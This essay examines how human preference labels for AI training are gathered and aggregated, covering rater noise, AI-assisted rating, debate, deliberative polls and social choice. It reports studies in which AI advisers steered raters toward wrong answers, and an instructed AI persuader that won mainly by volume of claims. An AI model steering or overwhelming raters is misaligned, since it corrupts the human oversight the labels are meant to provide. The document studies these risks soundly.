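When a judgment can be checked against the facts, its accuracy should take priority over later satisfaction and stability. People can all be content with a judgment that is wrong, and they can keep believing something false no matter how much time passes. Later satisfaction is informative mainly among people who know how things turned out and what the risks were. Stability alone is not evidence of quality, which is one reason to be wary of filtering out inconsistent raters.

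That leaves endorsement as the main test for questions of taste and value, but it is also the easiest test to contaminate, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results show. Researchers can make it more trustworthy by hiding which of a person's judgments came later.

### A study that would separate learning from noise

If a rater answers once before reading a page and once after, nobody can tell whether a different second answer reflects the page or ordinary inconsistency. Researchers need at least two answers from each stage. Suppose she chooses B with probability *p* before reading the page and *p′* afterwards, and that each answer is an independent draw. Two early answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two late ones with probability 2*p′*(1 − *p′*). An early and a late answer differ with probability *p*(1 − *p′*) + *p′*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average disagreement within stages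 from the disagreement between stages leaves only the change:

$$\big[p(1-p')+p'(1-p)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2p'(1-p')\big]=(p'-p)^2$$

If two answers from the same stage differ 32 percent of the time, and an early and a late answer also differ 32 percent of the time, the rater is inconsistent, but the page hasn't changed how often she chooses B. If an early and a late answer instead differ 68 percent of the time, the squared change is 0.68 minus 0.32, or 0.36, so the change is 0.6. This would happen if she went from choosing B 20 percent of the time to 80 percent.

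Keswani and colleagues already have the data for such a comparison, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session, but their figure of 6 to 20 percent pools the two kinds of disagreement. Memory could also distort the comparison. If people remember an answer from ten minutes ago but not one from last week, they will look more consistent within a session than they really are, and the formula will show a change that didn't happen. Researchers should therefore leave equal gaps between all the answers.

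The formula detects a change but not whether it is for the better. For that, researchers could have raters judge a mixture of pairs. In some, doctors have established which answer is sound, and in others the answers differ only in warmth. They would then assign each rater at random to one of four groups:

1. Raters who only wait.
2. Raters who read an accurate page about the medical facts.
3. Raters who read a page of the same length on an unrelated subject.
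4. Raters who read a confident argument for a senseless rule, such as always preferring the answer with more medical terms.

All raters would judge the pairs twice before this, twice after it, and twice more a month later. At the end, they would see their early and late choices side by side, without labels, and say which ones the developer should use.

If only the second group moves toward the sound answers, still prefers them after a month, and picks its later choices over its earlier ones when not told which are which, its members have learned something. If the fourth group moves just as far toward its senseless rule, raters are deferring to whatever they read, and the second group's improvement depends entirely on who wrote the page. Doctors can't grade the pairs that differ only in warmth, so the developer would have to judge those by whether the new choices last and whether raters pick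 them blind. If the new choices fail both tests, the developer has no reason to pay for a second opinion on warmth.

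## Do explanations and AI assistance inform raters or steer them?

An AI assistant can comment on the two answers a rater is comparing and reply to her questions, so it may help her more than a page about blood clots, which is the same for every rater. It can also push her toward one of the answers without her noticing.

Developers can get more than a quick click from raters in four ways, and each adds something different to the training data.

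| What the rater does | What the developer gets | In the calf case |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a reason | A choice, plus words that name what may have decided it | "A rules out a clot without any evidence" |
| Reads facts or a critique | A better-informed choice, if the facts or critique are sound | A vote from someone who knows that swelling in one leg can mean a clot |
| Hears opposing arguments | A choice made after hearing a case for each answer | A vote after one AI defends A and another defends B |
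| Reflects in dialogue with an AI | A transcript in which she works out her criteria | A rule such as "never reassure without grounds", with examples |

When a rater explains her choice after making it, she mostly adds information about that choice. Facts, arguments and dialogue can change the choice itself, so the developer also needs to know why it changed.

### Training a judge on raters' reasons

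A rater's vote for one answer over another doesn't show what decided it. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges using the sentence or two that raters had written to explain their votes. These judges are models that compare two answers, write out their criteria and give a verdict.

Developers usually reward such a judge when its verdict matches the rater's, which gives every word of its reasoning the same credit. Hong and colleagues instead ran one model with and without the rater's reason, then trained it to make the same word predictions without the reason as it made with the reason. For example, when a rater had called an answer "difficult to read" and the model was given that comment, it put almost all its probability on readability as the next criterion.

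The test questions were unlike the training data. On chat questions, the larger judge picked the better answer 80.5 percent of the time, against 74.1 percent for a judge trained on verdicts alone. On factuality, the figures were 79.2 and 71.8 percent. The judge trained on verdicts alone did better on one set of maths questions, by 87.4 to 84.2 percent, presumably because what makes a maths answer good is rarely in doubt. The two judges differed in training method as well as data, so the raters' reasons may not account for all of the gains.

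Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on raters giving reasons that identify what decided their choice, which raters may not be able to do. When Wu secretly swapped raters' choices, the reasons they gave for answers they had rejected were as long as their other reasons and took just as much time to write. One participant chose a reply explaining that the "morning star" is Venus, but was then shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as if it were their choice. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

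Such reasons can still improve a judge, because a criterion that sounds plausible after the choice is made may be a good one. But the judge then learns how raters justify their choices, which may differ from how they made them.

### Working out what "respectful" means

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps a person decide what she wants before it tries to predict her judgments. In their first study, people watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system works as follows:

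1. The user names a value, such as respect.
2. The system sorts recordings of the agent into groups and shows her a typical one from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she could consider.
4. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. If her view has changed, she can judge the recordings again.
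5. The system estimates how she would judge new recordings, and asks her about the one it is least sure of.
6. A language model with the whole conversation in view then judges further recordings on her behalf.

Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the system, gives an example of the third step. The model predicts that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then suggests she could also consider whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

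For the fifth step, the system measures its uncertainty about a recording as

$$U = 1-|p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}|$$

where the two probabilities are its estimates that she would and would not call the agent respectful. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, *U* is 0.1. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, *U* is 0.9, and asking her will probably teach the system more.

The researchers tested the system on 30 people from the University of Waterloo, 21 in the study of respect and nine in a study of dilemmas facing a self-driving car. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, each person labelled 50 scenarios. The system predicted these labels with 68 percent accuracy for respect and 65 percent for the self-driving car. A version given people's explanations but not the reflective dialogue reached 59 and 53 percent, so reflection added 9 and 12 percentage points.

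The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing on respect, because participants meant different things by the word. On the car dilemmas, where they agreed more, a network trained on pooled labels reached 77 percent and beat the dialogue system. However, it needed 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue used six examples.

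Thirty people from one university is a small and fairly uniform sample. The order of the steps is a bigger problem, because participants labelled the scenarios only after the system had suggested features to them. In interviews, several said the suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Suppose a participant had never thought about garbage until the system raised it, and then labelled scenarios partly by whether the agent collected any. The system would predict those labels well because its transcript included the conversation about garbage, while the version without reflection would miss them. Part of the 9-point gain could therefore come from people adopting the system's ideas.

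It probably isn't the whole gain, since only seven of the 21 people went back to revise their first judgments, and only one of the nine did in the second study. Blair and colleagues could find out by having people also label some scenarios before the dialogue, and by giving a comparison group the same time to reflect without suggestions. A participant can reject a suggestion, which partly answers the charge that designers substitute their values for the raters', but she can't consider a feature that she doesn't think of and the system doesn't suggest.

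### Critiques and evidence when the truth is known

Work on critiques began with the simpler aim of helping people find mistakes. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

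Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters. The raters checked sentences from real Gemini answers for factual accuracy, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of high-quality human raters. They focused on 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

Without help, individual raters correctly judged 71.3 percent of the sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. When they saw the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from websites, but not its reasoning or verdict, these figures rose to 79.3 and 64.0 percent, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those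 without help. Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped the raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

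In October 2026 a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern across many more tasks. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI in random order, each with a short rationale but without the AI's confidence. In another, the AI split a task into parts and filled in the answers it was sure of.

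Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. The majority of three raters was right 62.5 percent of the time without help, 61.7 percent with the candidate answers and 64.5 percent with the divided tasks. But on questions the AI answered wrongly, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the candidate answers, and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the divided tasks. On the lie-detection questions, when the AI's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

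For training, the fall in rater accuracy on questions the AI got wrong matters more than the steady average. The AI that supplied the candidate answers was wrong on 34.7 percent of all questions. Unassisted raters could therefore correct it on 0.347 × 0.367, or 12.7 percent, of all questions, while assisted raters could correct it on only 7.1 percent. A developer mainly needs human labels where the model is wrong, and assistance removed nearly half of those corrections. It also gives raters a shared source of error, which a developer can't remove by hiring more of them.

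### Two advisers instead of one

If one assistant misleads raters, a second could point out its mistakes. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and finds mixed results when debaters have no such text.

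*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single adviser. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease before and after talking to the AI. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, which argued for the true answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

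The single adviser did the most harm to judges who started with the right answer. In the 140 sessions where it argued for the wrong answer to such a judge, about half of the judges gave up the right one.

The comparison is a little unfair to single advisers, because a real assistant would be right more than half the time. In the published figures, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the single adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If those rates held for an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time, judges would be right roughly 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37 = 79 percent of the time. That beats debate, but the judges would do better still by copying the adviser. On these figures, debate is the safer choice only when the adviser is right less than about 70 percent of the time, or when the developer doesn't know how often it is right.

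Carro and colleagues used newer models and less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, which isn't far above guessing, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Accuracy started below 50 percent because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to hold a false belief about the subject. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

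AI judges may not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate with their fact-checkers, and it neither helped nor hurt. They suspect the raters may have ignored it.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle questions of value

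All these experiments detect bad influence by comparing raters' answers with the right ones. A developer who asks raters how blunt a medical warning should be has no right answer to compare theirs with. Jain and colleagues say that on questions about human preferences, humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. If so, the developer should ask people, but still has to decide whether to count what they think before or after an AI has advised them.

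Suppose ten raters split six to four in favour of a gentle warning over a blunt one. An assistant then tells them that blunt warnings save lives, and they vote nine to one for the blunt version. The share of rater pairs that agree rises from 47 to 80 percent. Developers often read higher agreement as a sign of better data, so on a question of value they can mistake steering for an improvement in quality.

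Accuracy tests are still useful for the factual part of the question. If blunt warnings do lead more people to see a doctor in time, a rater should know that. She may still think the benefit doesn't justify the extra fright, and a fact-checking score doesn't measure whether an assistant has talked her out of that view. In Coyne's terms, a developer can validate an assistant with accuracy tests when raters supply evidence of fact. These tests are not enough when raters have authority, because an assistant that the developer trained and instructed is then taking part in a decision that was supposed to be theirs.

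### Changing what raters think they are judging

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied information about the AI itself. They imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but a car that drives badly could go over the edge if trained on that preference. Similarly, a rater may prefer a medical reply that begins with several questions if she thinks the model can interpret the user's answers, and direct advice to see a doctor if she thinks it can't.

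To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After quality checks, they analysed responses from 46 people in each group.

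People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers counted only choices that people were extremely confident about, so the result may not apply to ordinary votes.

Dandekar and colleagues reasonably recommend telling raters about an AI's known limits. But the videos in their experiment gave two groups opposite impressions of what the car could do. Such a video informs raters if it shows how the AI typically behaves and misleads them if it doesn't, and raters have no way to check which is the case.

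Training algorithms assume a formula linking what people value to what they choose, but people don't always follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) changed how people make their choices to try to make them fit the formula. Participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Under one formula, *partial return*, people prefer the route with more points so far. Under another, *regret*, they prefer the route whose moves fell least short of the best available.

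Training people to use either formula made their choices fit it significantly better, but a better fit didn't always produce a better AI. Regret training produced reward functions that guided the vehicle well more often than the control group's did, but partial-return training gave comparatively poor results. When people learned a formula in this game and then judged routes in a different one, only partial-return training still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

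The researchers say their methods change only how people express their underlying values. That is plausible in a game where everyone had been told what each object was worth. But a rater of medical advice isn't told what each consideration is worth. If training leads her to stop considering how frightened a user might be, the developer can't tell whether she now expresses her values more clearly or has dropped one of them.

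### How far a persuasive assistant could move a rater

The best evidence of how much AI assistance could steer raters comes from studies in which an AI tries to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved people's views on UK policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Of the people who began opposed to a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

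The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

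Among people the researchers later recontacted, the AI's immediate effect was 12.9 points. If views on such questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. In the earlier budget example, a bias of 0.044 in quick votes was enough to justify paying for considered votes. An assistant this persuasive could bias considered votes by about ten times as much.

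This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, and a rating assistant normally wouldn't be told to do that. But an assistant can affect raters without such an instruction. The AI in Shi and colleagues' study was only supposed to help, and raters still missed more of its errors.

### Comparing the safeguards

Of the ways to help raters, giving them independent sources has the best evidence, at least for factual questions and for raters without much practice. A developer could have the assistant show quotations and links, withhold its verdict, and keep its contribution short. As with the two pages on clots, someone still has to select the quotations, so it would help if a separate organization chose the sources. There may be no source to consult when raters judge the warmth of a reply.

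Opposing explanations suit questions of value better, because a rater can hear the case for both a gentle warning and a blunt one. But a model may argue more persuasively for the side it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect, though it used an AI judge and, by its own account, a weak measure of the models' beliefs. A model trained to prefer blunt warnings may also argue for them more convincingly.

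Developers can measure the influence of one-sided arguments by assigning them to raters at random. Suppose 55 percent of unassisted raters prefer the gentle warning. That share rises to 75 percent among raters who hear only the case for it and falls to 45 percent among those who hear only the case for the blunt one, so the choice of argument can move the result by 30 points. Averaging the two groups gives 60 percent, which is 5 points higher than unassisted opinion because the case for gentleness was more persuasive. The developer couldn't see that imbalance without the unassisted group. Asking each rater to choose before she sees any advice would also provide a baseline, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it reduces deference as well.

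Asking raters to judge again after the assistance ends can show which changes in their ratings last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. No comparable study has followed raters of AI answers, but if persuasion fades similarly for them, their later ratings would reflect less of it. People also forget facts, however, so a rater who goes back to answer A after six months may have escaped the assistant's influence or may have forgotten what a clot is.

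Testing raters on a new example can help show whether an explanation informed or steered them. A rater who has understood the point about clots should apply it, without help, to a message about a swollen arm. Carro and colleagues ran a similar test by asking people about a related claim after a debate. Accuracy was 58.4 percent, up from 50.6 percent before the debate, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so the evidence that people carry over what they learn from debates is weak.

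The developer could also ask the returning rater what might cause the swelling. If she mentions a clot and still prefers A, she remembers the fact but no longer holds the assistant's conclusion, so the developer should use her later vote. If she has forgotten about clots, the developer should show her the plain facts again, without the assistant, before counting her vote.

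## Does informing or idealizing people change the collective result?

A developer trains on many votes at once, so a change of mind matters only if it changes the total. If seven raters switch from A to B and seven others switch from B to A, the result stays the same. But a few changes that don't cancel out can settle a question the group could not settle before.

### Nine raters and a new second choice

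Suppose nine raters rank three answers to the message about the swollen calf. A calls it a pulled muscle, B says it could be a clot, and C declines to discuss medical matters. All nine then read a page about clots.

| Raters | Ranking before the page | Ranking after the page |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Before the raters read the page, their majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six to three. The Borda count also produces a tie. It gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and each answer gets 9 points. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score all three answers equally.

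The last three raters would prefer the model to stay out of medicine (C), but if it has to answer, they want the kind reply (A). After reading about clots, they still put C first but now prefer B to A. B then beats each of the others by six to three, and the Borda scores are 12 for B, 9 for C and 6 for A. Nobody's first choice has changed, and the other six raters' rankings are the same as before.

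The new rankings all fit on a line that orders the answers A, B, C from least to most cautious. Each rater has a favourite point on the line and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The old ranking C, A, B did not fit this line because it put the middle answer, B, last.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Here the median voter is the fifth of the nine raters, who favours B. That rater joins everyone who wants more caution in choosing B over A, and everyone who wants less in choosing B over C.

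True information can also create a cycle. Suppose instead that the last three raters start with C, B, A and then read the accurate page about nights wasted in emergency departments. If it persuades them that B would do more harm than A, they move to C, A, B, and the collective result changes from a clear winner to a cycle.

### Thirteen questions before and after a weekend of discussion

Many theorists expect deliberation to prevent cycles, because people who discuss a question tend to reach a shared view of what it is about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from Deliberative Polls. Organizers interview a random sample of the public, send balanced briefing materials to those who agree to come, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, question competing experts,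 and then answer the original questions again. In America in One Room, a poll that Lerner, Siu and Bradburn studied, more than 500 US voters discussed five national issues. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the format in 2023 to ask people in four countries how AI chatbots should behave.

List and colleagues used nine older polls, in which people had ranked three to five options on 13 questions, mostly about electricity supply in Texas. Their measure, *S*, is the largest share of people whose rankings fit on a single line. For the nine raters, *S* rises from 6/9 before the page to 1 after it.

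| Public attention before the poll | Questions | Average *S* before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Deliberation brought rankings closer to a single line, except on questions that people had already heard a lot about. Those questions also had fewer options, which raises *S*, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment. *S* rose by an average of 0.15 among people who knew more of the relevant facts at the end, compared with 0.05 among the rest. Learning may explain that difference, but so may education or an existing interest in the subject.

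People did not generally come to agree on the answer. First choices became more concentrated for only four of the 13 questions. Similarly, the nine raters found a winner without changing their first choices.

All 13 questions already had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated, so deliberation wasn't needed to resolve a cycle. It did change the winner on eight of the 13. In one Texas poll, 69 percent of people with a clear first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants, and 17 percent wanted energy conservation. After a weekend of deliberation, the figures were 29 and 51 percent. The number of people with a clear first choice also rose from 149 to 224, so people changing sides account for only part of the shift.

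Most raters have probably thought as little about how an AI should phrase a medical warning as Texans had about electricity planning. If so, informing them could well change which answer wins, but it is less certain that this would prevent cycles. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports simulations in which deliberation tended to produce *single-plateaued* preferences, where a person can have several equally good favourites. It argues that the usual explanation, based on a shared view of the question, does not apply to such preferences.

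### Information, discussion or who took part

A weekend of deliberation includes reading, talking and listening to experts, and any of these might change people's minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, to separate some of these influences. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property-tax revenue. The researchers randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss taxes first. Everyone answered the questions again between the two sessions, when both halves had received the same briefing materials but had discussed different subjects.

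The table shows how opinions on tax sharing changed. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and higher numbers mean stronger support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over full local control.

| Change on tax sharing | Discussed taxes first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Support, up to the midpoint | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| Support, after the midpoint | +0.09 | +0.32 |
| *S*, up to the midpoint | +0.21 | +0.07 |
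| *S*, after the midpoint | −0.02 | +0.21 |

Each half changed its views on tax sharing mostly while discussing it, so the sessions themselves must have caused most of the change. Opinions on the airport moved less, and the two halves did not differ significantly on it at the midpoint. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year, compared with seven on tax sharing.

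The experiment can't separate the effect of information from that of discussion, because every session combined small-group talk with answers from experts. Correct answers to the factual questions about taxes rose by 40 percentage points among people who discussed taxes first, compared with 6 points among the other half. A good lecture might have had the same effect. This matters to developers because a page of facts costs less than a panel of raters. A developer could test whether discussion adds anything by giving everyone the page and randomly choosing half of them to discuss it.

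Of the 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came, and they were somewhat better educated than those who stayed at home. This self-selection can't explain the changes, because Farrar and colleagues compared the same people before and after and assigned the order at random. But it does limit how far the final result applies to everyone else.

### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation can also take place without people talking to each other directly. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in four steps:

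1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one.
4. The members criticize that draft, and the language model revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

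In the Deliberative Polls, by contrast, agreement on first choices usually fell. One likely reason is that the Habermas Machine selects the drafts it predicts people will approve of. It also provides no experts and does not check facts. If nobody in a group knows that a long flight can cause a clot, the machine may well produce a version of answer A that they all like.

A developer could copy the way this procedure checks its predictions. The machine narrows the options by predicting what people would prefer, but the members then read the chosen statement and judge it themselves, so they can reject a bad prediction.

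### Predicting what an informed public would choose

Political scientists can also estimate what the collective result would be if people were informed, without informing anyone. In 1996 Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections, and in 2003 Scott Althaus did it for opinion surveys. These estimates are called *enlightened preferences*.

The method starts with a survey that records people's opinions, their demographic details and their answers to some factual questions. An analyst then fits a regression such as

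$$P(y_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta k_i+\gamma\cdot x_i+\delta\cdot k_i x_i)}}$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if person *i* chooses answer B, *k*<sub>i</sub> is that person's score on the factual questions, and *x*<sub>i</sub> describes the person's age, income and so on. The coefficient *β* measures how knowledge relates to the choice, and *δ* lets that relation differ between groups. The analyst then sets everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leaves *x*<sub>i</sub> unchanged, and averages the predicted probabilities of choosing B.

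Suppose a developer has two groups of raters and simply divides them into those who know about clots and those who don't:

| Group | Share of all raters | Know about clots | Choose B if they know | Choose B if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| Older | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Currently, 30 percent of raters choose B. If the developer counted only the raters who know about clots, B would get 49 percent and lose, because more than half of those raters are older. The regression method keeps each age group at its original share of all raters and predicts that 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 percent would choose B if everyone knew.

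*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reviews this method's findings. In Althaus's surveys, full knowledge shifted collective opinion by 6.5 percentage points on average. Bartels found differences of up to about five points in six presidential elections, but none large enough to change the winner. Later studies found a probable change of outcome in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to choose from.

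Ahlstrom-Vij proposes that governments count these predictions as the result of an election. Everyone would still take part by answering interview questions about their preferences and political knowledge, but the average of the model's predictions would determine the outcome. He tries this on a survey of 2,194 British people about the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for remaining rises from 49.4 percent to a predicted 54.5 percent.

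Ahlstrom-Vij denies that this would replace people's preferences with someone else's, because he holds that a person's real preferences are her informed ones. Suppose someone supports cutting immigration only because she wrongly believes it would help the economy. When she learns the truth, she regrets her own choice in a way that she doesn't regret a stranger's identical choice. He takes this to show that she acted against what she wanted all along. That is reasonable for someone who does change her mind, but the model can't identify those people because it gives each voter a probability based on how other people answered.

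### Does knowledge cause the difference?

The prediction is right only if uninformed people would think like informed people of the same demographics if they became informed. Informed people may differ in other ways the survey did not measure.

Suppose half of the raters trust doctors. Of these, 60 percent know about clots and 50 percent choose B. Among the other half, 20 percent know and 10 percent choose B. Within each half, raters who know about clots choose B as often as those who don't. Overall, 30 percent of raters choose B, but 40 percent of those who know about clots do. A model without a measure of trust would predict that informing everybody would raise B's share by 10 points, when the share would stay the same.

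Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum result may have a weakness of this kind. When he adds a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the model, the predicted support for remaining drops from 54.5 to 51.9 percent, so the effect of knowledge falls by about half. He leaves these attitudes out of his main model because learning about politics may affect whether people develop or express them, and holding them fixed would then hide part of the effect of knowledge. But if authoritarian attitudes instead make people less likely to learn about politics, leaving them out makes an effect of the attitudes look like an effect of knowledge. The survey measured both at once, so it can't show which came first.

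He also recommends averaging several reasonable models, which protects against an odd choice in one model but not against something that all of them leave out. David Estlund worries more generally that education might come with some unknown bias. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that anyone who demands certainty that no such bias exists would have to reject every electoral system, since all of them can misrepresent voters in unknown ways. That is a good answer when the bias is only a possibility, but it is less convincing when adding one known variable halves the estimate.

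A developer can test the assumption by informing a random sample of raters about clots and comparing their votes with the model's prediction. Following Althaus, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a weekend with good information does not make people fully informed, because well-informed people also have habits of thought that take longer to acquire. A failed test on a broad political question might therefore prove little. But the calf example depends on one medical fact, which a page should be enough to teach. If the model predicts that 52 percent will choose B and only 40 percent of the newly informed raters do, the developer should trust the raters' votes over the prediction.

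### Idealized advisers can still disagree

Perfect information might not remove the need for a vote. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) considers theories on which moral facts depend on what a community of rational, informed and impartial advisers would prefer. If all the advisers had to agree, they would need no rule for combining their views.

The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational advisers would agree, because their desires must have a justification that other people could also recognize. Adler replies that this demands more than rationality is usually thought to require. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and still favours much higher income taxes, because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Another adviser with the same facts but different deep values could reason just as well and disagree. Adler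 accepts that no adviser would prefer an outcome in which more babies are tortured, but he finds it easier to believe that advisers could differ over whether physical harm is worse than a loss of liberty. The choice between missing a clot and frightening many healthy people looks more like the choice between harm and liberty.

He then asks which rules could combine the advisers' rankings, and sets four main conditions:

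- The rule respects unanimous preferences.
- It gives every adviser equal weight.
- Its comparison of two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.

Adler proves that with three or more options, only one rule meets these conditions. Under this *Unanimity Rule*, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser considers it at least as good. If two advisers have opposite preferences, the rule leaves the options unranked. (Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem says that no acceptable rule exists, but Arrow required a complete ranking, and Adler doesn't.)

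This rule can't rank A and B for the nine raters, before or after they read the page, because three prefer A to B and six prefer B to A. Coherent extrapolated volition allows for such a deadlock because Yudkowsky's AI may decline to act, but a reward model has to score every answer.

A developer can escape the result by giving up one of the conditions. If all the rankings are single-peaked on the same line, the fourth condition isn't needed, and majority voting becomes possible. Information could help produce such rankings, as it did for the nine raters. But Adler also requires the same pattern of rankings to give the same result on every question. If advisers could disagree in any way on enough other questions, this requirement brings back the Unanimity Rule for every question.

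Training with the Bradley-Terry formula does not satisfy the third condition, because its scores follow the Borda order. Idealizing the raters would change their rankings, but the developer would still have chosen the rule for combining them.

### When quick and considered labels share a dataset

A developer may also combine different kinds of judgment without intending to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. It proves that Bradley-Terry training still ranks answers by how often raters prefer them, with the hidden contexts mixed in proportion to how often they occur. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, so it won't hold exactly if a developer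 collects considered labels mainly on difficult questions.

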